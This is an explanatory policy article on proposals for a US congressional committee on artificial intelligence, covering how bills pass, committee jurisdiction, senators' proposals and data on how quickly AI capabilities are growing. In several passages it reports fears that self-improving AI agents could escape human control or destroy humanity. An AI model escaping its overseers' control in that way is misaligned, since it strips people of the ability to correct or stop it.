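# A select committee on artificial intelligence in the US Congress: proposals, precedents, design and the argument about speed

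## How a bill moves through Congress and what kinds of committee exist

A select committee on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a panel of members of the US Congress that deals only with AI. Congress has no such committee now. It handles AI through committees whose subjects it last reorganised in the 1970s, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023), which calls for dedicated technology committees. Between March and early July 2023, eight committees or subcommittees held at least ten hearings on AI.

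Since 2023 members of both parties have proposed putting artificial intelligence under one committee. The idea became practical in November 2026, when Democrats won both the House of Representatives and the Senate, as the Associated Press reported in *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026). A new Congress organises its committees when it first meets. The proposals differ mainly in whether the committee could write bills or only study the subject. It is hard to judge how much that matters without knowing how a bill normally becomes law.

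### From introduction to signature

Imagine a House bill that requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report serious safety incidents. It also preempts state law, replacing the states' own rules with one federal standard. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a similar real bill with all of these parts. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July 2026.

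Any House member may introduce a bill. The Speaker, who leads the House, then refers it to the committee or committees that cover its subject. Referral rarely stops a bill, but the committee chair often does. Each committee receives far more bills than it can take up, and the chair chooses which ones get attention, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's own nonpartisan research staff. A chair who dislikes a bill can stop it by leaving it off the agenda, without having to argue against it or win a vote.

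If the chair is willing, the committee may hold a hearing, where company executives, officials or researchers testify and answer questions. The more important step is the markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee marked up ten AI bills, including the AI Security and Innovation Act. According to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, Obernolte offered a substitute for that bill's whole text, the committee adopted it and further amendments by voice vote, and other members offered amendments but withdrew them. A majority of the committee can then report the bill, formally sending it to the full House. Chairs seldom schedule a markup they expect to lose, so committees rarely vote a bill down at this stage.

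A reported bill goes onto a calendar, a list of bills the House may consider. The majority party's leaders decide which of them reach the floor. This step is a barrier for AI bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The leaders usually use one of two routes. Under "suspension of the rules", the House debates for 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and needs a two-thirds vote to pass the bill, so a united minority can block it. Otherwise, the Rules Committee, on which the majority holds nine seats to the minority's four, writes a special rule that sets the length of debate and the amendments members may offer. The House can then adopt the rule and pass the bill, each by majority vote. If the leaders refuse to act, 218 members can force the matter to the floor by signing a discharge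 petition.

The Senate gives its majority much less control. A single senator's objection prevents quick consideration by unanimous consent. Most questions have no limit on debate, so opponents can filibuster, or delay a vote indefinitely. The Senate can end debate through a cloture vote, which normally needs 60 of the 100 senators. Sixteen senators must sign the cloture motion, the vote comes two session days later, and up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow if it succeeds. Opponents can force this process twice, on the motion to take up the bill and on the bill itself. Final passage needs only a simple majority.

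Getting sixty votes in the Senate almost always requires votes from both parties. According to USAFacts, neither party began a Congress with more than 59% of the seats in either chamber from 1995 to the 2026 election. An election-night tally in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave Democrats 53 Senate seats, including two independents, with counting unfinished. If that number holds, the imagined bill needs votes from at least seven Republican senators.

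Both chambers must then agree to identical text. Often the second chamber accepts what the first one passed. If it does not, the two can trade amended versions or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group of members from both chambers who negotiate a compromise. A majority of each chamber's negotiators must approve the result, and both chambers must then pass it without changes. The negotiators come mainly from the committees that handled the bill, which gives those committees a second chance to shape it. In the Senate, the compromise may need another cloture vote.

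Finally, the bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the president does neither, it becomes law unsigned, except in some cases when Congress has adjourned. Congress rarely overrides a veto, which takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. In practice, the president's views shape a bill much earlier. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies.

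A new committee could change the early part of this route, where chairs hold most of the power. Unless Congress also changed the floor rules, House leaders would still control the schedule, and the 60-vote threshold and the veto would remain.

### Why an AI bill goes to so many committees

A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which it may act. House and Senate rules define those subjects broadly (commerce, the courts, the armed forces), and AI touches most of them. The table lists the main claims to jurisdiction over AI. Most come from the *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), a guide for congressional staff by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

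| Part of AI policy | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection and rules for companies | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Research, technical standards and testing | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Copyright, patents, privacy and the courts | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Cybersecurity of civilian infrastructure | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
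| Federal agencies' own use of AI | Oversight and Government Reform | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Military uses | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Use by the intelligence agencies | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Effects on workers and schools | Education and Workforce | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |

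The House and Senate divide AI issues differently among their committees. Export controls on AI chips belong to the foreign policy committee in the House and to the banking committee in the Senate. Commercial regulation and technical standards fall to two House committees but to a single Senate one. The House Energy and Commerce Committee describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorizing committee, meaning one that writes programs and rules instead of appropriating money. A bill on AI companies would most naturally go to that committee, though others also have claims to jurisdiction.

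A House bill normally goes to every committee with jurisdiction over any of its provisions, so the number of referrals depends on what the drafters include. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) went to two committees, Energy and Commerce first and Science in addition, according to LegiScan. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a package of more than twenty proposals on research, education, crime and federal purchasing, went to seven, according to GovInfo. The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), a bill to preempt state AI laws, went to twelve, including Veterans' Affairs and Small Business, according to Plural Policy.

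Even when a bill is referred to twelve committees, usually only one can block it. The Speaker must name one committee as primary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, once that committee reports the bill, the Speaker usually gives the others a deadline, and a committee that misses it can no longer hold up the bill. The Speaker rarely sets a deadline for the primary committee, so it can hold a bill for the whole Congress. The others can mostly just delay the bill or amend their own portions.

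The Senate normally sends a bill to the one committee with jurisdiction over its predominant subject, which is usually the subject that takes up the most text (Oleszek, 2021, *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*). A bill that raises revenue goes to the Finance Committee even if the tax provisions are short. Sending a bill to several committees is rare and usually requires the consent of every senator. Senators can also bypass committee by objecting at the right moment, which places a bill directly on the calendar, but the bill will probably get no floor time without support from the committee that would have received it.

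Committees have reason to compete for early AI bills because each referral in the House sets a precedent for later bills of the same type. If a bill becomes law, the House parliamentarian presumes that the committee that produced it has jurisdiction over later amendments to that law. A committee that gives up an AI bill in 2027 may therefore lose jurisdiction over the subject for years. Any plan to move AI into a new committee would take jurisdiction from existing committees, whose chairs have reason to resist.

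### Committees and the bodies that resemble them

CRS distinguishes legislative jurisdiction, the authority to receive bills and report them, from oversight jurisdiction, the authority to use hearings and investigations to examine how laws and programs work. A committee can have oversight jurisdiction without legislative jurisdiction. Much of the disagreement over an AI committee is about whether it should have both.

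Standing committees are permanent and normally have both. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025) counts 20 in the House and 16 in the Senate. These committees divide work among subcommittees, such as the House Judiciary subcommittee whose name includes artificial intelligence. A subcommittee can send a bill only to its parent committee.

Congress creates select committees for a particular purpose, often to deal with a new issue that cuts across the standing committees' subjects. The Senate calls some of them special committees, but there is no fixed difference in powers. Most are temporary, though the House's select committee on intelligence is permanent and works much like a standing committee. Oleszek notes that the Senate gives most of its select committees no legislative jurisdiction. The House can create a select committee that receives bills and draw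 its members from the committees that would otherwise handle them.

Joint committees have members from both chambers. The four permanent ones conduct studies or do administrative work, such as overseeing government printing, and do not consider bills. A joint select committee is created for a single task, and Congress can give it more power. In 2011, Congress let a joint select committee on the federal deficit consider legislation.

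The type of measure used to create a committee determines whose agreement is needed. A simple resolution needs the approval of only one chamber. A concurrent resolution needs the approval of both but does not go to the president. A statute needs the approval of both chambers and either the president's signature or a veto override.

| Body | Who creates it | Can it subpoena (legally compel testimony or documents)? | Can it report bills? | Can it spend money? |
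|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee | One chamber, in its standing rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a budget its chamber approves |
| Subcommittee | Its parent committee | Yes, within its parent's rules | Only to its parent | From its parent's budget |
| Select or special committee | One chamber, usually by simple resolution | If the resolution allows it | If the resolution allows it; usually not in the Senate | If its chamber funds it |
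| Joint committee | Both chambers, by statute or concurrent resolution | If the founding measure allows it | The present ones cannot | If Congress funds it |
| Joint select committee | Both chambers, by statute or concurrent resolution | If the founding measure allows it | If the founding measure allows it | If Congress funds it |
| Leadership task force | Party leaders, by announcement | No | No | No budget of its own |
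| Member caucus | Members who share an interest | No | No | No budget of its own |
| Outside commission | Usually Congress, by statute | If the statute allows it | No, it can only recommend | Yes, if Congress funds it |

The last three rows are not committees, though news coverage can make them sound like committees. The House has already tried a task force on AI, which Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up in February 2024 with 24 members from 20 committees (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND OBERNOLTE INTRODUCE BIPARTISAN BILL TO ADVANCE AMERICAN LEADERSHIP*, 2026). It consulted more than a hundred experts and published recommendations. To turn those into law, its two leaders had to introduce an ordinary bill in April 2026, the one the House sent to seven committees.

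### The change of Congress in January 2027

A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, even if a committee has reported it or one chamber has passed it. To try again, a sponsor must reintroduce the bill, and referral starts over. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *119th United States Congress*. The FRONTIER Act faces this deadline, and as of September 2026 its record listed no action after its referral in July.

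The 120th Congress convenes the same day. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that they will also control the power to subpoena. The majority party chairs every committee, so Democratic chairs will replace Republican ones in deciding which AI bills get a hearing or a markup.

A select committee would be easier to create in the House than in the Senate. A House majority can create one alone, by simple resolution. Senators can filibuster such a resolution, as they can most other business, so Democrats there would need either the consent of all senators or 60 votes for cloture. A joint committee always needs the Senate's agreement, and it also needs the president's if Congress creates it by statute.

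## Who has proposed an AI committee, and what each would set up

The House could create an AI committee more easily than the Senate, but most recent proposals come from senators. Five Democratic senators called for one between September and December 2026. Three proposed a Senate select committee, and two proposed a joint committee with the House. Two House Republicans raised the idea earlier, in 2023 and 2025, and two policy organisations have also made proposals.

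Most of the members proposed a committee in a few sentences of a letter, talk or interview. They said more about why Congress needs one than about how it would work, so whoever drafts the founding resolution will have to decide most of the design.

### Early proposals from the House and the Brennan Center

Mike Waltz, then a Republican representative from Florida, suggested an AI committee on 5 June 2023 in a webinar at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. Burgan, a reporter for the government technology site MeriTalk, quoted him as wanting "a very small and select committee that spans different jurisdictions", made up of the members who best understood AI. Waltz may have meant "select" in its everyday sense of carefully chosen. He did not say which chamber the committee would belong to or whether it could write bills.

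Waltz worried about bad laws as well as slow lawmaking, and said Congress was as capable of making things worse as of helping. He saw a case for slowing AI development until some regulation was in place, but feared that a slowdown would let China pull ahead. If forced to choose, he said, he would take poorly regulated Western AI over Chinese AI. A small committee of well-informed members would suit someone worried about both bad laws and slow lawmaking, whether or not it produced strict rules.

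The following month, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, proposed broader committees covering technology as a whole. Such a committee would still have plenty to do if interest in AI faded. But it would take more jurisdiction from the existing committees, giving their chairs more reason to oppose it.

In early 2025 Jay Obernolte, who had co-chaired the House's AI task force, called for a House select committee to follow it. The task force had published its final report in December 2024, and Obernolte wanted a place to launch the bills that would carry out its recommendations, according to FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI*. He said he did not know whether the new body should be "a working group or task force or a select committee", only that the House needed a "nucleus" of members focused on AI.

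The form matters because only a select committee could have the power to issue subpoenas or report bills. Obernolte also left open whether a select committee would handle bills itself or draft them for the existing committees to consider. Those committees were already objecting. The House has not created the select committee, and Obernolte has since worked through ordinary bills.

The history of the CREATE AI Act, which Obernolte supports, suggests a limit to what a new committee could achieve. The bill would give a lasting legal basis to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. Committees in both chambers approved it in the previous Congress, but it did not become law. Obernolte thought colleagues had feared that taxpayers would have to pay for the computing. A select committee might have helped him answer that fear,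 but it could not have given the bill a floor vote.

### Two requests to Senate leaders in September 2026

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, made the most detailed of the Senate proposals. On 9 September, a date given by Targeted News Service, which redistributes press releases, he wrote to John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. He asked them to support a select committee from the start of the next Congress. The main points appear in the Office of Senator Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*:

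- Both parties would share the committee's membership and its leadership.
- The committee would have the power to subpoena.
- It would have to produce "actionable legislative recommendations".
- It would hold hearings on national security concerns and respond to AI's effects on workers and the economy.
- It would assess risks to children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections and critical infrastructure.
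- It would examine AI's demand for energy, and study how the United States could set safeguards while staying ahead in AI development.

The word "recommendations" suggests that the existing committees would still turn the findings into bills and report them, though Gallego's office did not say so outright.

Gallego's office linked the letter to warnings from inside the AI company Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company, warned that the industry was rushing to build AI systems that can improve themselves and could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist there, then put the chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade at more than ten percent. Gallego wrote that Congress did not need to settle experts' disagreements about timelines or probabilities before acting. He also cited an estimate that AI could add nearly $7 trillion to the world economy over ten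 years.

Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, also asked the same two leaders for a bipartisan Senate select committee on 28 September. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, described its purpose as coordinating AI policy and helping Congress keep pace with the technology. Coordination could be a modest task, such as keeping the existing committees from duplicating each other's work. It could also mean deciding which committee acts on a bill, which the chairs would be much less likely to accept.

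Republicans controlled the Senate when Gallego and Luján wrote, so either plan needed Thune's cooperation. After the November election, the decision was up to the Democrats, who then had to choose a leader.

### How the contest for majority leader made the committee an issue

On 12 November Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced that he would run against Schumer for majority leader. A tracker called The 29th Vote counted 16 Democratic senators for Schumer and six for Van Hollen, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. Three more opposed Schumer without naming an alternative, and about 31 were undecided or had not made their position clear. With so many votes open, senators could ask both candidates for commitments.

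John Hickenlooper of Colorado used that chance to ask both candidates for an AI plan that the new leader could start on the first day. In his letter of 19 November (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he complained that the Senate was acting too slowly. He wanted the plan to include support for outside evaluation of AI, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and clear rules to hold AI companies accountable. He also asked the candidates to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little human control.

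Hickenlooper was more tentative than Gallego or Luján. He wrote that the Senate "should consider" a select committee with enough "power and resources" to keep up with AI, but he did not specify which powers. He expected it to complement the existing committees and keep public attention on AI. He also expected it to help make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI, a claim Republicans could cite as a reason to vote against creating the committee. He did not call for it to be bipartisan.

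The Associated Press covered the proposal the day after the letter, in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), and reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish AI guardrails quickly in the new Congress.

In a public reply to Hickenlooper on 23 November, Van Hollen proposed a bipartisan joint committee with the House. Because AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate, he wanted the new committee to hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation. The existing committees would meanwhile get more support to oversee the AI industry.

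The joint committee was one part of Van Hollen's longer plan, and he did not want all legislation to wait for it. He said the Senate should start at once on enforceable rules and work out a long-term framework alongside them. He called for mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers and stronger export controls. He also wanted to ban self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control, and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on technical subjects.

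Van Hollen also used the issue of AI to criticise Schumer's leadership. At a press conference the week before, he compared the Senate to a glacier and the risks of AI to a rushing stream. But as majority leader, Schumer had organised the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings between senators and outside experts, and in 2024 the organisers published a roadmap of priorities based on them.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argued the day before the leadership vote that Schumer had made a serious mistake in 2023 by conducting much of the Senate's AI work in private. Both work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that objected to off-the-record meetings at the time. Their complaint is one reason to prefer a formal committee, which would normally hold its hearings in public, though it would have to close some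 of them if it dealt with classified information.

Schumer won the vote on 1 December, according to Sivak's *Schumer defeats Van Hollen in race for Senate Democratic leader* (2026). Newly elected Democrats voted along with returning senators.

During the contest, Schumer's spokesperson promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI. The spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had been working for months with incoming Democratic committee chairs and other senators on an agenda for January. In the statement that Giella quoted, the spokesperson neither accepted nor rejected a new committee, although Gallego, Luján and Hickenlooper had all proposed one to Schumer by then. An agenda built with the chairs probably favours the existing committees over a new one that could report bills. A new committee that only investigated and made recommendations would threaten the existing committees less.

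### Joint committee proposals around and after the vote

Around the time Van Hollen's proposal for a joint committee was defeated, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued for a temporary one in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The center based its case on one danger, automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. It called the threat "significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively". Gallego, by contrast, had justified his committee by citing a range of issues, from elections to energy.

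Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who had supported Van Hollen, made the most ambitious proposal. In an interview published on 7 December, she called for a bipartisan joint committee on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946 to oversee civilian and military uses of nuclear technology. She also wanted an immediate pause on the most advanced AI models, new data centres and sales of powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

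Later that day Slotkin (2026) wrote that the committee should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". No committee can pass a law by itself, so she most likely meant that it should be able to report bills. That would make it stronger than any of today's permanent joint committees.

Slotkin called the committee the "first step" towards real guardrails on AI. The committee and her proposed pause do not depend on each other, and the pause is much more controversial. A senator could support a joint committee and expect it to reject the pause. But opponents of the pause may also resist the committee because its sponsor already wants a pause.

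### How the proposals compare

The table compares the proposals from members of Congress. "Not stated" means that the member's remarks, as described above, do not settle the point.

| Member and date | Chamber | Power to report bills | Subject | Party balance | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz (R), June 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | AI, across existing jurisdictions | Not stated | Not stated |
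| Obernolte (R), early 2025 | House | Undecided | AI, starting from the task force's recommendations | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gallego (D), 9 September 2026 | Senate | Not stated; would make recommendations | AI broadly, including security, jobs, children and energy | Bipartisan members and leaders; numbers not stated | From January 2027; end not stated |
| Luján (D), 28 September 2026 | Senate | Not stated | Coordination of AI policy | Bipartisan; numbers not stated | Not stated |
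| Hickenlooper (D), 19 November 2026 | Senate | Not stated | AI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Van Hollen (D), 23 November 2026 | Both | Not stated; would develop legislation | AI | Bipartisan; numbers not stated | Not stated |
| Slotkin (D), 7 December 2026 | Both | Yes, on the likely reading of "pass laws" | AI safety | Bipartisan; numbers not stated | Not stated |

The three members who said most about the committee's work differ on what it should do. Gallego's committee would investigate and make recommendations, and the existing committees would probably still write the bills. Van Hollen proposed that the new committee develop legislation while the existing ones handle oversight. Slotkin wants one committee to do both.

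Van Hollen's plan also leaves unclear whether the joint committee's power to "develop" legislation would let it report a bill or only draft one. If it could only write a draft and hand it to the Senate Commerce Committee, that committee's chair could ignore it. If the joint committee could report the bill itself, the chair could not block it that way.

A "bipartisan" committee would not necessarily give the two parties equal power, since ordinary committees also have members from both parties and the majority can usually outvote the minority. Gallego's call for bipartisan leadership goes further, though he could have meant two equal chairs or a chair from one party and a deputy from the other. None of the members proposed a specific ratio of seats, and only Waltz expressed a preference about the committee's size.

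Any Senate or joint committee will probably need Republican votes. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster of the founding resolution. But the two Republicans in the table made their proposals in the House before 2026, and Waltz left Congress in January 2025. Obernolte is the more plausible ally now because he has continued to work on AI bills with Democrats.

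Other Republicans are also interested in regulating AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quoted the governance expert Nuala O'Connor, who saw support in both parties for safety requirements. It also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans favoured safety guardrails for AI. But a Republican senator who wants those guardrails may prefer to write them in the Commerce Committee, especially if that senator already sits on it.

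## The argument that ordinary committees are too slow for AI

Several of the senators who proposed an AI committee gave the same reason: Congress is acting too slowly. The full argument has four premises.

1. AI capabilities change substantially within months.
2. A federal law usually takes a year or more to pass.
3. AI could cause serious harm in the meantime.
4. A dedicated committee would shorten the wait.

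The evidence that AI changes quickly is strong, but it is much less clear that a new committee would help, because several AI bills stalled in 2026 after a committee had approved them.

Legal scholars were concerned that technology changes faster than the law that governs it before today's AI existed, and they call this the pacing problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a related dilemma. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and it is much harder to change. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert gave the pacing problem its fullest treatment in a 2011 collection of essays. Marchant has mostly recommended tools that do not depend on a legislature, such as industry standards. So a person can accept that law lags behind technology without concluding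 that Congress needs another committee.

The Center for AI Policy's *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* applied the idea to Congress around the end of 2024. The center, an advocacy group, complained that Congress had deliberated for two years while developers released more powerful systems every few months. It was criticising the House task force on AI, whose 273-page report used the word "catastrophic" once, in a footnote. The task force dealt only with AI, so the complaint also gives reason to doubt that a specialised body will act quickly or focus on the worst risks.

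### How fast AI is changing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

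Growth may have sped up since then. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used the same update to estimate roughly tenfold annual growth since 2024, up from 3.3-fold under the older estimate. It also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A separate measure, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, found a doubling time of 4.8 months on a set of machine learning tasks.

These measurements are better evidence of rapid growth than of any model's exact ability. METR timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. A language model estimated all of WeirdML's human working times. The two methods also produced different results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its horizon was about 38 hours on WeirdML. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put METR's estimate at about 12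 hours and warned against taking that number literally. Both figures predate several model releases.

In the WeirdML results, six models in a row set a new record between April 2025 and February 2026, about one every two months. If a House committee scheduled a hearing on the best available model, a better one could easily replace it before the markup.

Computing power is growing quickly too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. A Congress lasts 24 months, long enough for about 2.7 doublings, so the chips sold per quarter would provide about six times as much computing power at the end of a Congress as at the start. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported a similar pace of growth in the record power capacity of a single site.

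| Measure | Doubling time | Growth over a two-year Congress, if the pace held |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of the largest data centre (Epoch AI) | 10 months | About 5 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter (Epoch AI) | 9 months | About 6 times |
| Length of tasks completed, 2019–2025 trend (METR) | 7 months | About 11 times |
| Length of tasks completed (*WeirdML Time Horizons*) | 4.8 months | About 32 times |

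The pace may not continue. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

A sixfold rise in new computing power also does not make AI six times as dangerous. Companies use many of the chips to serve customers with existing models, and a model trained with six times the computing power is not six times as capable. Whether a capability does harm depends on who can use it, what safeguards the developer has added and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents, even though Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at the start of that period. Such polls would probably miss a rare but severe attack,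 or one on a company or government agency. Danger can also grow faster than computing power, since a small gain in capability could make a dangerous task possible for the first time.

### Why automated research would make delay more costly

The Center for American Progress argues for a joint select committee mainly on the grounds that AI research and development could be automated. Human researchers are scarce and slow to train, but AI systems are easy to copy, so a developer whose models could do research would gain a large research staff as fast as it could obtain computing power. Each generation of models could then help build the next one sooner. Progress would then be faster than the doubling times in the table imply, and Congress would have less time than past trends suggest.

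Outsiders might also learn about advances in AI late, because a company can use its best model for internal research long before selling access to it. Congress therefore could not judge the state of AI from public releases alone.

There are early signs of this change. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That rate cannot last long, because over a two-year Congress it would multiply usage by almost 17 million. The figure also measures how much the researchers use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries. They still need computing power for experiments, and slow experiments could hold up research even if AI wrote all the code.

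The uncertainty is a reason to collect information early. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposed 23 measures, including a law requiring companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research. It also recommended a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that works on AI testing and standards.

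Existing committees already have bills on both subjects. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including those they use only internally. The House Science Committee has approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law. The danger of automated research is therefore a good reason for Congress to hurry, but it does not show that it needs a new committee to write the law.

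### How long a law takes

Few bills become law. Members of the 118th Congress, which met in 2023 and 2024, introduced about 16,000 bills, and Congress enacted 274 laws, fewer than 2 percent of that number. The figure makes Congress look somewhat less productive than it is, because leaders often combine smaller bills into one large one. Sponsors also introduced many bills that they knew had no serious chance of passing.

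For the bills that succeed, the time varies enormously. The table counts from the introduction of the earliest clear version of each law.

| Law | Subject | Introduced | Became law | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act | Pandemic relief | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 days |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Surveillance and terrorism | 2 October 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 24 days |
| National AI Initiative Act | Coordination of federal AI research | March 2020 | 1 January 2021 | Over 9 months |
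| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes | June 2024 | 19 May 2025 | 11 months |
| CHIPS and Science Act | Semiconductors and research | May 2020 | 9 August 2022 | Nearly 27 months |

"A year or more" is a fair estimate for a large and contested technology law, but too long for some narrower ones. The two AI laws in the table each took less than a year. The National AI Initiative Act passed as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress enacted over President Trump's veto. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the Senate in 2024, lapsed when that Congress ended, and became law four months after its sponsors reintroduced it.

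The two fastest laws show that the procedure does not require a year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again when the pandemic shut down much of the economy, party leaders agreed that they had to act and negotiated most of the text themselves, without needing a new committee. The Senate passed the CARES Act 96–0.

The Congress of 2025 and 2026 could also finish a bill quickly when its leaders wanted to. The Senate passed a major bill on permits for energy projects 62–33 in November 2026, and the House passed it 249–176 on 1 December, according to News From The States' *US House clears bill to streamline federal environmental permitting* (2026). Trump signed it two days later, according to News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026). Those dates cover only the final stage of a years-long debate. But the bill became law over the objections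 of many Democrats, so leaders can move quickly without near-unanimous support.

### Congress's record on AI

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). But Congress has not passed a law that sets safety requirements for frontier developers.

Some of the delay comes from disagreement about whether states should regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. That November, Republicans were again looking for a way to pass similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they left it out of the defence bill that Congress passed the following month. The 99–1 vote suggests that senators rejected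 the ban because they opposed it, not because they lacked time to consider it, though a specialised committee might have found a compromise.

Less controversial bills stalled at a later stage. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the CAISI bill and 29–0 for a bill to make the shared national pool of AI computing permanent, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It also approved most of the other AI bills that day unanimously. None of these bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

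The committee advanced the CAISI bill partly by postponing its hardest question, how much funding the office should get. The bill authorised $20 million a year. Obernolte, its sponsor, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the office would need. The chair, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure and promised to settle it later. A committee with its own AI experts might have had the advantage of a ready answer, but the lack of one did not delay this committee's vote.

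Senators had trouble getting votes as well. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI. A year later they were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Solender describes the same obstacle in the House. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that would last until after the election. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, privately urged his party's leaders to create a bipartisan select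 committee if the party won the House.

### The FRONTIER Act as a test case

The FRONTIER Act is a better test of the argument because it would regulate frontier developers directly and no committee has yet approved it. It began with a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026 and which Roll Call described in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

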